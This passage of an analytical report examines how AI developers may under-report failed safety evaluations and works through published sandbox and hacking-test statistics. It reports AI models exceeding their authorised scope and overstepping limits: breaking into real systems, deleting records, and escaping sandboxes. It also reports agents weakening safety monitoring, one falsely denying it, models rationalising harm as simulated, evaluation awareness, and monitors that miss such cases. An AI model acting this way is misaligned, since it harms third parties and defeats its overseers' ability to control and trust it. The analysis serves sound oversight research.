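where p(x) is the probability of publication and ∝ means "is proportional to". Readers see only the published studies, so they need some further information to work out p(x).

Replications can provide an estimate. Suppose researchers repeat many published experiments exactly and publish every repeat. If the originals had been published regardless of their results, pairs with an original result of 2.5 and a replication of 1 would be as common as pairs with an original of 1 and a replication of 2.5. If the first kind is ten times as common, a result of 2.5 was ten times as likely to be published as a result of 1. Using large replication projects in economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as others.

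If there are no replications, the model can compare precise studies with imprecise ones. Without selection, the imprecise studies should find the same range of effects with more noise, so any departure from that pattern suggests selection. Andrews and Kasy used this method to estimate that studies finding a significant negative effect of minimum wages on employment were about three times as likely to be published as studies with no significant result. For studies of whether deworming makes children heavier, they estimated that those with no significant result were more likely to be published, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no selection.

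Both approaches would be difficult to apply to AI developers. Outsiders usually can't repeat a developer's tests exactly. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that training has cut a model's toxic answers by 80%. Developers almost never release the testing software behind such a claim, or the "reward model" that scored the answers during training. Ulurmak and Kurban add that a product can keep its name while its weights, filters and tools change, so a later test may examine a different system. The second approach needs standard errors, and it assumes that a study's precision is unrelated to the size of the true effect. Developers might break that assumption by building their largest tests for the rarest kinds of failure.

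Even with ideal data, a selection model cannot show how many tests a developer ran. A developer that publishes all its favourable results and a fifth of its unfavourable ones would have the same published record as one that ran twice as many tests and published half of its favourable results and a tenth of its unfavourable ones. But the ratio between the two publication rates is enough to correct an average. Suppose a set of cards contains 90 favourable results and 10 unfavourable ones, and the model estimates that favourable results were five times as likely to be published. The 10 unfavourable results then count as 50, so the corrected share of unfavourable results is 50 out of 140, or 36%, instead of 10%.

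Withheld results are harder to correct for if researchers also adjust the results they publish. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) re-examines a large body of psychology studies with an average published effect of 0.53 standard deviations. After correcting for both practices, it estimates that the true average is 0.17 and that withholding alone would have raised the published average to 0.96. Adjusting results apparently removed about half of that bias, presumably because it helped small effects get published alongside large ones that arose by chance. In research on development aid, adjusting results seems to have made the bias worse.

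### Pooling results from many releases

One system card has too few comparable tests for any of these methods, but the cards from several developers over several years might have enough. If a third of the unwelcome results were missing, as in the balance tests, about 430 independent p-values would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. But tests from the same card are not independent. Judging by the margin of error, Snyder and Zhuo's 2,950 balance tests carried about as much information as 650 independent ones. If AI evaluations are as correlated as those tests, a pool would need about 2,000 of them, all from comparisons where there was no real difference.

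*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 AI models. It found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

Reuel and colleagues examined 181 groups of results in which several organisations had measured the same thing. In 94 of those groups, the figures differed by more than 5%, the threshold the researchers chose. They did not allow for chance, and different settings could explain many of the gaps. But chance alone should not consistently favour the developer. If developers' own safety figures were usually better than outsiders' figures for the same model, readers would have reason to suspect that developers had chosen favourable settings or left out worse runs.

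Researchers could also apply the idea behind the caliper test to developers' own danger thresholds. Suppose 24 scores in a pool of cards lie within two points of a threshold, 18 below it and six above. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this favourable to the developers would happen about 1% of the time. Such a split would not prove that the developers had hidden anything, because a team that sees a score just above the threshold may retrain the model until the score falls.

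A third approach is to follow each evaluation from one card to the next and see which ones disappear. In an invented example, 40 evaluations show a worse result than before and 160 show the same or a better one. The next cards drop 12 of the 40 (30%) but only 16 of the 160 (10%). A difference this large would rarely occur by chance. Developers also drop evaluations that models have saturated, but those mostly have good results, so dropping them would tend to reduce the difference. The method can't detect a test that a developer has never published.

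### Do rates from other fields apply to AI developers?

The "one third" from economics and the 22 unpublished trials out of 36 from medicine don't measure what system cards leave out, but there are good reasons to expect AI developers to be at least as selective. Like the drug companies, they test their own products and profit from good results, but no regulator holds a full set of their internal tests for researchers to compare with the published ones. Running an evaluation again also costs far less than running another trial with 150 patients, so developers may have many more results to leave out.

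Selective reporting also occurs in machine-learning research. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to beat conventional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse. However, these were academic papers about performance, not safety reports.

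There are also reasons to expect less selection. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the drug companies had withheld the missing trials or journal editors had rejected them. Developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can reject a bad result, and adding one may take only a paragraph. Once a model is on sale, outside testers can look for faults missing from the card, which may discourage a developer from hiding those that are easy to find.

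A more basic difficulty is that AI tests, unlike drug trials, have no clear unit to count. The hypothetical team that tried twelve configurations published one score, so 11 of its 12 tests are missing if each configuration counts as a test, but nothing is missing if the whole evaluation counts as one. A removal rate from medicine doesn't determine which unit to use.

Rates also vary widely within a single field. The FDA's files show that the share of trials with unpublished results was zero for two of the 12 antidepressants and 67% for another, so even an accurate average for the AI industry would be a poor estimate for any one developer. Rates change over time too. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined four newer antidepressants, approved after medical journals and US law had begun to require more openness about trials. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%)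 were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and the published results overstated the drugs' benefits by half as much. The study covered only 30 trials of the newer drugs and could not show that the new rules caused the change. The older figures are still the closer comparison for AI developers, because few outside rules currently require them to publish results.

A reader can sometimes estimate how likely a model is to be safe without knowing exactly how often developers publish failed tests. Suppose a developer published a test for its last model but leaves it out of the new model's card. As in an earlier example, 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones would pass the test. Before noticing the omission, the reader gives the model a 50% chance of being safe. The reader also thinks it 90% likely that the developer ran the test again, and assumes that it would have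 published a pass. If developers publish 8% of their failures, roughly the share of unfavourable trials that the 2008 study found were published as unfavourable, the omission lowers the chance that the model is safe to 16%. If they publish 47%, the chance falls to 20%.

The likelihood that the developer ran the test matters much more. If the reader thinks there is only a 20% chance that it did, the omission lowers their estimate of the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 46% at the lowest, under either publication rate. Finding out whether the developer ran a missing evaluation is therefore more useful than refining an estimate of how often developers hide bad results.

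## What is known about unreported testing at AI developers

When a developer publishes no result for a safety test, usually only the developer knows whether it ran the test. Some evidence has reached the public through audits, outside reviewers and developers' own disclosures. This evidence needs sorting because a result can be missing for five different reasons. The developer may never have run the test, or may have run it and published nothing. It may have published the result late, or with parts removed. Or it may have reported the test for one model and dropped it for the next.

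Arguments about hidden testing often treat these five cases as one, although they affect a published claim in different ways. A test that nobody ran can't have failed, so it doesn't add to the number of looks. The reader just knows less about the model. A late result is a hidden look only until it is published. Removing part of a report does the most damage when the missing part is less favourable than the rest. In all five cases, a missing report doesn't show that a model failed a test.

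### Tests that nobody ran

The clearest examples come from developers explaining what went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that no evaluation in its release process had tracked this behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the formal scores and a trial with users looked good, and the company released the update. OpenAI therefore had an unfavourable, though informal, result before the release, and disclosed it about a week afterwards.

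In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into other people's computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The auditing had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Anthropic has since added one, and it thinks other gaps probably remain.

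Neither company's formal tests covered the behaviour that later caused trouble, so correcting the published results for unreported test runs would not have helped readers anticipate it.

Developers can also drop checks by outsiders. Between August and October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

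Critics sometimes make the much stronger accusation that a developer released a model with no safety testing. This is hard to confirm from outside, because a developer that has published nothing can still say it tested in private, and sometimes that turns out to be true.

### Late cards and missing ones

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card until 16 April. In the meantime, critics complained that one of the most capable models in the world had no safety report. Google told the technology news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and had already tested the model's safety.

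xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card. Researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but xAI did not publish a card until 20 August. For six weeks, then, Grok 4 was an example of tests that a developer had reportedly run and not published, and after that it was an example of late publication. Anyone who had taken the missing card as proof of missing tests would have been wrong. The delay still mattered, because people were using the model for those six weeks with no way to check the reassurance.

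A much larger count of missing reports covers China. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, which Reuters had reported. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of the models, or 3.6%. Nine of those results were available at or before launch, so the other 22 apparently came later. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. For the remaining 13, the companies presumably published something about safety, but no result for that model.

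The 3.6% depends heavily on what counts as a release. The total averages about 95 models per company in under six years, which suggests that it includes many small or slightly altered versions. If a company publishes test results for the largest model in a family of twenty, this kind of count may include results for only one release out of twenty. The period also begins in 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results. A count of each company's leading models since 2024 would better show current practice. The figures cover no American companies, so they can't show whether Chinese developers publish less than American ones.

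SemiAnalysis's researchers acknowledged that the companies could have tested privately. Some probably had to, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for public services that can influence opinion, though they don't require companies to publish it. The count is good evidence that very few safety results for these models are public, but it provides almost no information about how many tests the companies ran and none about how many their models failed.

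### Subjects that developers stopped reporting

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at a broader set of developers but a narrower set of subjects. The seven subjects included bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They used a standard scheme to score 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 sources that appeared after release, 152 of them entirely from outsiders. They also interviewed developers.

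Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more broadly and more rigorously. But only the developer can give authoritative information on what its training cost, where its data came from or who moderated it.

The decline is the best available evidence that developers drop subjects from their reports from one release to the next, at least across the industry. But it doesn't cover the tests that matter most for release decisions. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint work with METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and similar bodies from their scores because it mainly concerns other dangers, such as biological weapons. Reporting on those dangers could have grown while reporting on bias shrank.

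The interviews suggest that some gaps have little to do with bad results, because developers often give these disclosures low priority unless they help with adoption of the product or a regulation requires them. A missing result counts against a model only if the developer would have been more likely to publish a good one. If the developer would have left the subject out either way, the omission should not change a reader's estimate of the result.

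Simula's researchers compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores. They judged that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than the other two companies. Either comparison alone would have given a misleading impression of Anthropic's disclosure.

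OpenAI's retirement of its two saturated prompt-injection evaluations is another example. Neither company is known to have dropped a test because its new model failed it, and no confirmed case is known at any other leading developer.

Simula also pointed out that in AISI's testing, which Anthropic reported in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Its resistance to prompt injection and its handling of self-harm risks had also worsened. Simula's researchers thought that Anthropic had reported these regressions quietly, under a reassuring headline, and they saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Readers can correct for this presentation by reading the whole card, but they can't correct for results that were left out.

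Simula's findings also suggest that outsiders may not be able to replace what developers leave out. Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users, so an outside tester might mistake its effect for a lack of ability. Some of the strongest benchmark results in the card relied on internal testing software, very large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public, so outsiders couldn't reproduce them.

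### What the public version left out

Removing parts of a report before publication is routine. By late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI had the final say over which parts of outside testers' reports went into its system cards. Someone would have to read both the original and published versions of a report to tell whether the missing parts were worse than the published ones.

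Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger of catastrophic harm from the company's models, including some it has not released. Anthropic published a redacted version in August and showed METR the internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

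They also wrote that examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the closest thing on record to a confirmed gap between private and public results, and the private evidence was less favorable, as would be expected from selective reporting.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report and did not examine the monitoring system. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but removed nothing, so the public knows about the gap between the public and internal versions partly because Anthropic allowed METR to describe it. There is a legitimate reason to withhold examples of what a monitor misses, since they could teach an attacker, or a future model trained on the text, how to get past it. Still, readers of the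 public version had a more favourable view of the monitoring than the full evidence justified, and they can't tell by how much. The missing examples did not change METR's overall judgment that the risk was low.

The public and private versions of the same risk report also differ in how they describe AI's acceleration of Anthropic's research, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

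Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, because 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would naturally have assumed a comfortable margin, with an estimate of perhaps 1.3 or 1.5, and could not have known that the company was unsure whether it was above or below 2. A claim that something is below a threshold omits most of the information if it doesn't say how far below. Nothing Anthropic published was false, and it could give this impression without hiding any tests.

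METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can do little to check such judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is commercial and perhaps also about safety, and it would apply equally to favourable and unfavourable evidence.

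### A search through 481 million transcripts

Developers almost never publish how many runs they searched before reporting what they found. Anthropic did after its models broke into real systems, and the numbers show how hard it can be for a company to know what its own records contain.

The incidents took place in "capture-the-flag" exercises built by an outside partner, in which a model must retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and wrote that neither company had noticed the misconfiguration until the previous week. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security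 company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The third involved an unreleased research model, which stopped once it identified its surroundings as real.

Anthropic had found the first three incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents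 and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first search failed because it left out some of the relevant files. It is unclear whether anyone would have noticed this if Anthropic had not been preparing material for an outside investigator. A developer can thus search for a problem, report in good faith that it found three cases, and be wrong about the number.

The second search is more reassuring, but it also has limits. It found all four known incidents, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four before the scan, so this was not a blind test. Planting artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan caught might have been a better test. When Anthropic tested a newer set of monitors on the incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning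 led them to classify its setting as a simulation. The large scan did catch that case, but it might miss a similar one.

The search also covered only one kind of problem, so its first stage would probably have excluded a case in which a model deceived its users without using the internet. The phrase "no other cases of similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder cases, which Anthropic did not count in its summary.

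Knowing the total number of transcripts does not settle how often such incidents happen. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same target four times. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but that is a nearly meaningless measure of the models' inclinations, since in most of those transcripts the model had neither a hacking task nor an open connection. When AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own hacking exercise, the model exceeded what the testers had authorised in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. In Anthropic's simulated version of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These tests measured somewhat different behaviour, but a developer could accurately quote one in 69 million to sound reassuring or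 80% to sound alarmed.

The January incident also shows that a result can go unreported without anyone deciding to withhold it, whereas Rosenthal's psychologists knew which results they had left unpublished. Anthropic ran the exercise as part of its regular testing before release. Such an exercise tests whether a model can capture the flag, and anything else the model does is recorded only in the transcript. The seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. The evidence stayed in Anthropic's files for about seven months because nobody had read it with this question in mind.

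### Bad results that developers published

AI developers have released a good deal of bad news about their own systems, which is some evidence against the claim that they bury it. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Four days later, ABC News reported, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

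The disclosures often came late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also gives no total against which to compare its 19 cases. Its agents may have carried out millions of tasks in that period, which would make 19 a tiny fraction, or it may have published only some of the cases it found. It may also have missed some. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

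Anthropic has also published damaging material about itself. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates the nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted without authorisation and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also released the full transcript of the incident with the malicious Python package. In July, it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew some of this reassurance, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, that their behaviour was misaligned, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' statements.

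These admissions are evidence of openness, but they are weaker evidence that developers disclose failed evaluations. When a model breaks into somebody else's system, the owner may notice, and may talk to journalists or sue. AISI had published its own account of the nine runs before Anthropic published its investigation. A developer gains little from silence when outsiders may reveal the incident anyway. A failed evaluation inside the company has no outside victim and often no outside witness, so staying silent about it is much less risky.

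The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so the company had no record of what the filters would have flagged. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out, and the numbers are public because Anthropic published them in its own report.

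The case also shows a limit of disclosure. Anthropic could admit that the filters had been off, but it could not look up how many dangerous requests had got through, because nobody had recorded them. Counting them would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

### Has anyone suppressed a failed evaluation?

People inside the companies are the most likely source of proof that tests go unreported, but the best-known insider account of safety testing is about rushed testing. In July 2024, OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the employees were right, the tests were less likely to find problems, and a clean result was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. The employees did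 not allege that OpenAI had seen a failing result and withheld it.

Court filings describe a case closer to suppression at Meta, though in its social media business. In November 2025 Reuters reported on filings from a lawsuit by American school districts, which described a 2020 Meta study. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the result. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried evidence of harm. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. As with Anthropic's inconclusive influence-campaign test, it is unclear whether the company would have objected to the method if it had liked the result.

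The evidence on AI safety evaluations supports a narrower charge than critics often make. Developers have published model cards late, cut material from public reports and stopped reporting some subjects. In at least one case, the withheld material was less favourable than what the developer published. There is no confirmed public example of a leading developer running a safety evaluation, seeing the model fail, and leaving out the result to protect a claim about a model it released.

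The lack of a confirmed example is more reassuring if suppressed results are likely to become public. Suppose each one had a 10% chance of surfacing through a leak, a lawsuit or an outside reviewer. If the industry had suppressed ten results, there would still be a 35% chance that none had become public. With fifty, the chance would be about 0.5%. The 10% is a guess, and leaks are not independent, since one employee may know of several cases. But unless suppressed results at AI companies are much less likely to surface than this, the lack of a confirmed example is fair evidence against large-scale suppression and rather poor evidence against a handful of cases.

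## Two published results worked through

Readers who can't rule out a handful of suppressed results have to ask whether hidden tests could have produced each published figure. They can answer this fairly well from the published numbers for two results from 2026, one from Anthropic's tests of its own models and the other from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### Anthropic's weakened sandbox

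Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic tested whether the model would stay inside a deliberately weak sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, summarised this as a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. The strength of that claim depends on which older model is used for comparison. Breaches fell by more than nine-tenths compared with Mythos 5, and an unfavourable result would be a run in which Mythos 5.2 escaped nearly as often as its predecessor. The gap with Opus 5.5 is 0.2 percentage points, and one or two more breaches in a run could reverse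 it. Mythos 5.2 still left its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, or about one in 32.

The correction depends on the number of scenarios. If Anthropic gave each model the same number and ran each scenario once, there were at least 359, the smallest total for which two whole numbers round to 3.1% and 3.3%. With 359 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would have left the sandbox in 11, Opus 5.5 in 12 and Mythos 5 in about 140. If the models faced different numbers of scenarios, the total for each could be lower, so a smaller test is also worth checking.

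Anthropic generally evaluates several checkpoints, so some unreported looks at the results are plausible. A deliberately high guess is ten checkpoints, five prompt wordings, four ways of weakening the sandbox and five definitions of a breach, which multiply to 1,000 looks.

With 100 scenarios per model, the counts would be about 3 and 39. If the two models were equally likely to leave the sandbox, chance would produce a gap this large in Mythos 5.2's favour about five times in 100 billion. Correcting for 1,000 looks raises that to five in 100 million. The break-even count, at which the corrected figure reaches 5%, is about a billion looks with 100 scenarios and far higher with 359.

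Selection could have exaggerated the size of the fall. If Anthropic had run the 359 scenarios a hundred times on each model, then published the highest rate for Mythos 5 and the lowest for Mythos 5.2, the true rates would be around 33% for Mythos 5 and 6% for Mythos 5.2, which is still more than a fivefold difference.

These calculations treat the hidden runs as repeats of one test, but some configurations may be more dangerous than others. If Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox in a quarter of scenarios under some unpublished prompt, the 3.1% would be accurate for the published configuration but misleading about the model as a whole. The comparison with Mythos 5 would be more reliable, because a prompt that makes one model leave the sandbox more often may well do the same to the other. It would fail only if the unpublished prompt removed most of the gap between their rates.

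The difference from Opus 5.5 is a single breach in 359 scenarios, with a p-value of about 0.8, so it is not statistically significant even without a correction. Detecting a true gap of 0.2 points with 80% power would take roughly 120,000 scenarios per model.

Anthropic could instead claim that Mythos 5.2 is not much worse than Opus 5.5. With 359 scenarios, the 90% confidence interval runs from 2.4 points better to 1.9 points worse. That just passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of two points, but one unreported look at the data would be enough to undo the pass. Nearly all of the reduction in breaches was already present in Opus 5.5, so the result is weak evidence that anything new in Mythos 5.2 reduced them.

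### When the model suspects a test

Readers could not tell from the number of unreported runs whether Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it thought it was being tested. Pogorelec reports that the model more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's August risk report had already listed as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

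*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses how Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in another part of its testing, an automated audit of the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

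As a rough calculation, suppose suspicion also shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, and the model never left the sandbox in those. All the breaches would then come from the other 57%, at a rate of 5.4%, which is above the overall 3.1% but far below Mythos 5's 39%. For suspicion to explain the entire fall, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognise about 92% of the scenarios as tests and never leave the sandbox in those, while breaking out in the rest as often as Mythos 5.

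The 43% can't settle this, because it comes from different tests and counts only cases where the judge could connect awareness to a choice. Very high awareness is also possible. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to its own hacking exercise, excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from part of the analysis because the model's awareness of being in a simulation was too high for the researchers to trust the results. The paper reports the exclusion and the reason for it, so readers can judge whether it was justified.

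A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated, and used this to justify continuing. Other models tended to hold back when they suspected that their alignment was being evaluated. Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models in the follow-up, and the researchers think this suspicion may partly explain why.

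Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 are also the two models with the low sandbox figures. If similar reasoning affected the sandbox test, which nobody has shown, the 39% for Mythos 5 might be too high as a guide to ordinary use and the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 too low. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use. Good behaviour calls for more caution when the model suspects a test, because it may be behaving well for that reason.

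The sandbox result therefore supports a large improvement over Mythos 5 in this test, and some improvement in ordinary use seems likely. It isn't enough to conclude that the model is safe in general. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. But in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he argues that the company's marginal risk judgements come down to "vibes". The p-value of five in 100 billion applies to one comparison and doesn't make that wider judgement more precise.

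### Nine runs out of 43

AISI's *Incident Report* on its July 2026 hacking exercise covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters for these runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, meaning actions beyond the scope of the test, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of the remaining 44.

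A single such run refutes any claim that Mythos 5 always keeps within the limits of its task, so that conclusion needs no correction for multiple looks. The rate is harder to estimate. Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online, so the nine runs may amount to fewer separate events. AISI also used two simulated networks, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to wrongly treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. In other runs, the agent exceeded its scope even though it had the instructions it needed. The 21% is an average over these conditions, so fixing the prompts might well lower it.

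Selection may also have biased the rate upward. AISI examined this exercise closely because its security monitoring had flagged unusual data transfers, and an exercise singled out because something went wrong will tend to have a higher rate than the tester's other exercises. AISI then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

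We can use the break-even calculation to test how much selection matters here. If the true rate were 5%, an exercise with 43 independent runs would produce nine or more bad ones about once in 4,300 attempts. AISI would have needed to run about 220 such exercises to have a 5% chance of getting at least one result this bad. If the true rate were 1%, it would have needed more than 100 million. So if the runs were roughly independent, selection is a poor explanation for the result. The agents' reuse of each other's material is a better reason to doubt the exact percentage.

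The counts are less useful for ranking models. Comparing Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.017, but this overstates the evidence if a reader picked that pair from the 21 possible pairs of the seven models after seeing the results. A clean record is also weak evidence about an individual model. The five models without a bad run averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine independent runs cleanly 12% of the time.

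Järviniemi and colleagues later built a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models on it. They found that other models would also take unsanctioned actions like those in the worst July runs. This is better evidence that the problem extends beyond one exercise than 43 more runs of that exercise would have been.

### Five runs at a time

We can also use the published counts to imagine a tester that disclosed less. AISI reported all 43 runs, and nobody is known to have done what this example describes.

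Suppose Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions at a rate of 9 in 43 runs, or 21%, and a tester runs the exercise five times. The chance that none of the five runs includes an unsanctioned action is (34/43)^5, or 31%. If the tester runs four batches of five, the chance that at least one batch has no unsanctioned actions is 1 − (1 − 0.31)^4, or 77%. The tester could then publish only that batch and truthfully write that the model kept within its limits in all five runs.

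The four batches contain 20 runs in total, and the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.9%. The tester will therefore almost always detect the problem, but a reader who sees only the best batch will usually see a clean result.

The result depends on the true rate, which 43 runs are too few to estimate precisely. At least one of the four batches will be clean about 96% of the time if the true rate is 11%, and 39% of the time if it is 35%. A clean batch is more likely if the runs influence each other. In the extreme case where all five runs in a batch turn out the same way, at least one of the four batches would be clean 99.8% of the time.

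After five clean runs from a single batch, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 45%, so a careful reader who knows the number of runs can already see that the test was weak. If the batch was the best of four, the limit rises to 58%. If all 20 runs had been clean and the tester had published them, it would be 14%. A reader who knows that the published batch had five runs, but not how many batches there were, can't tell which of these limits applies.

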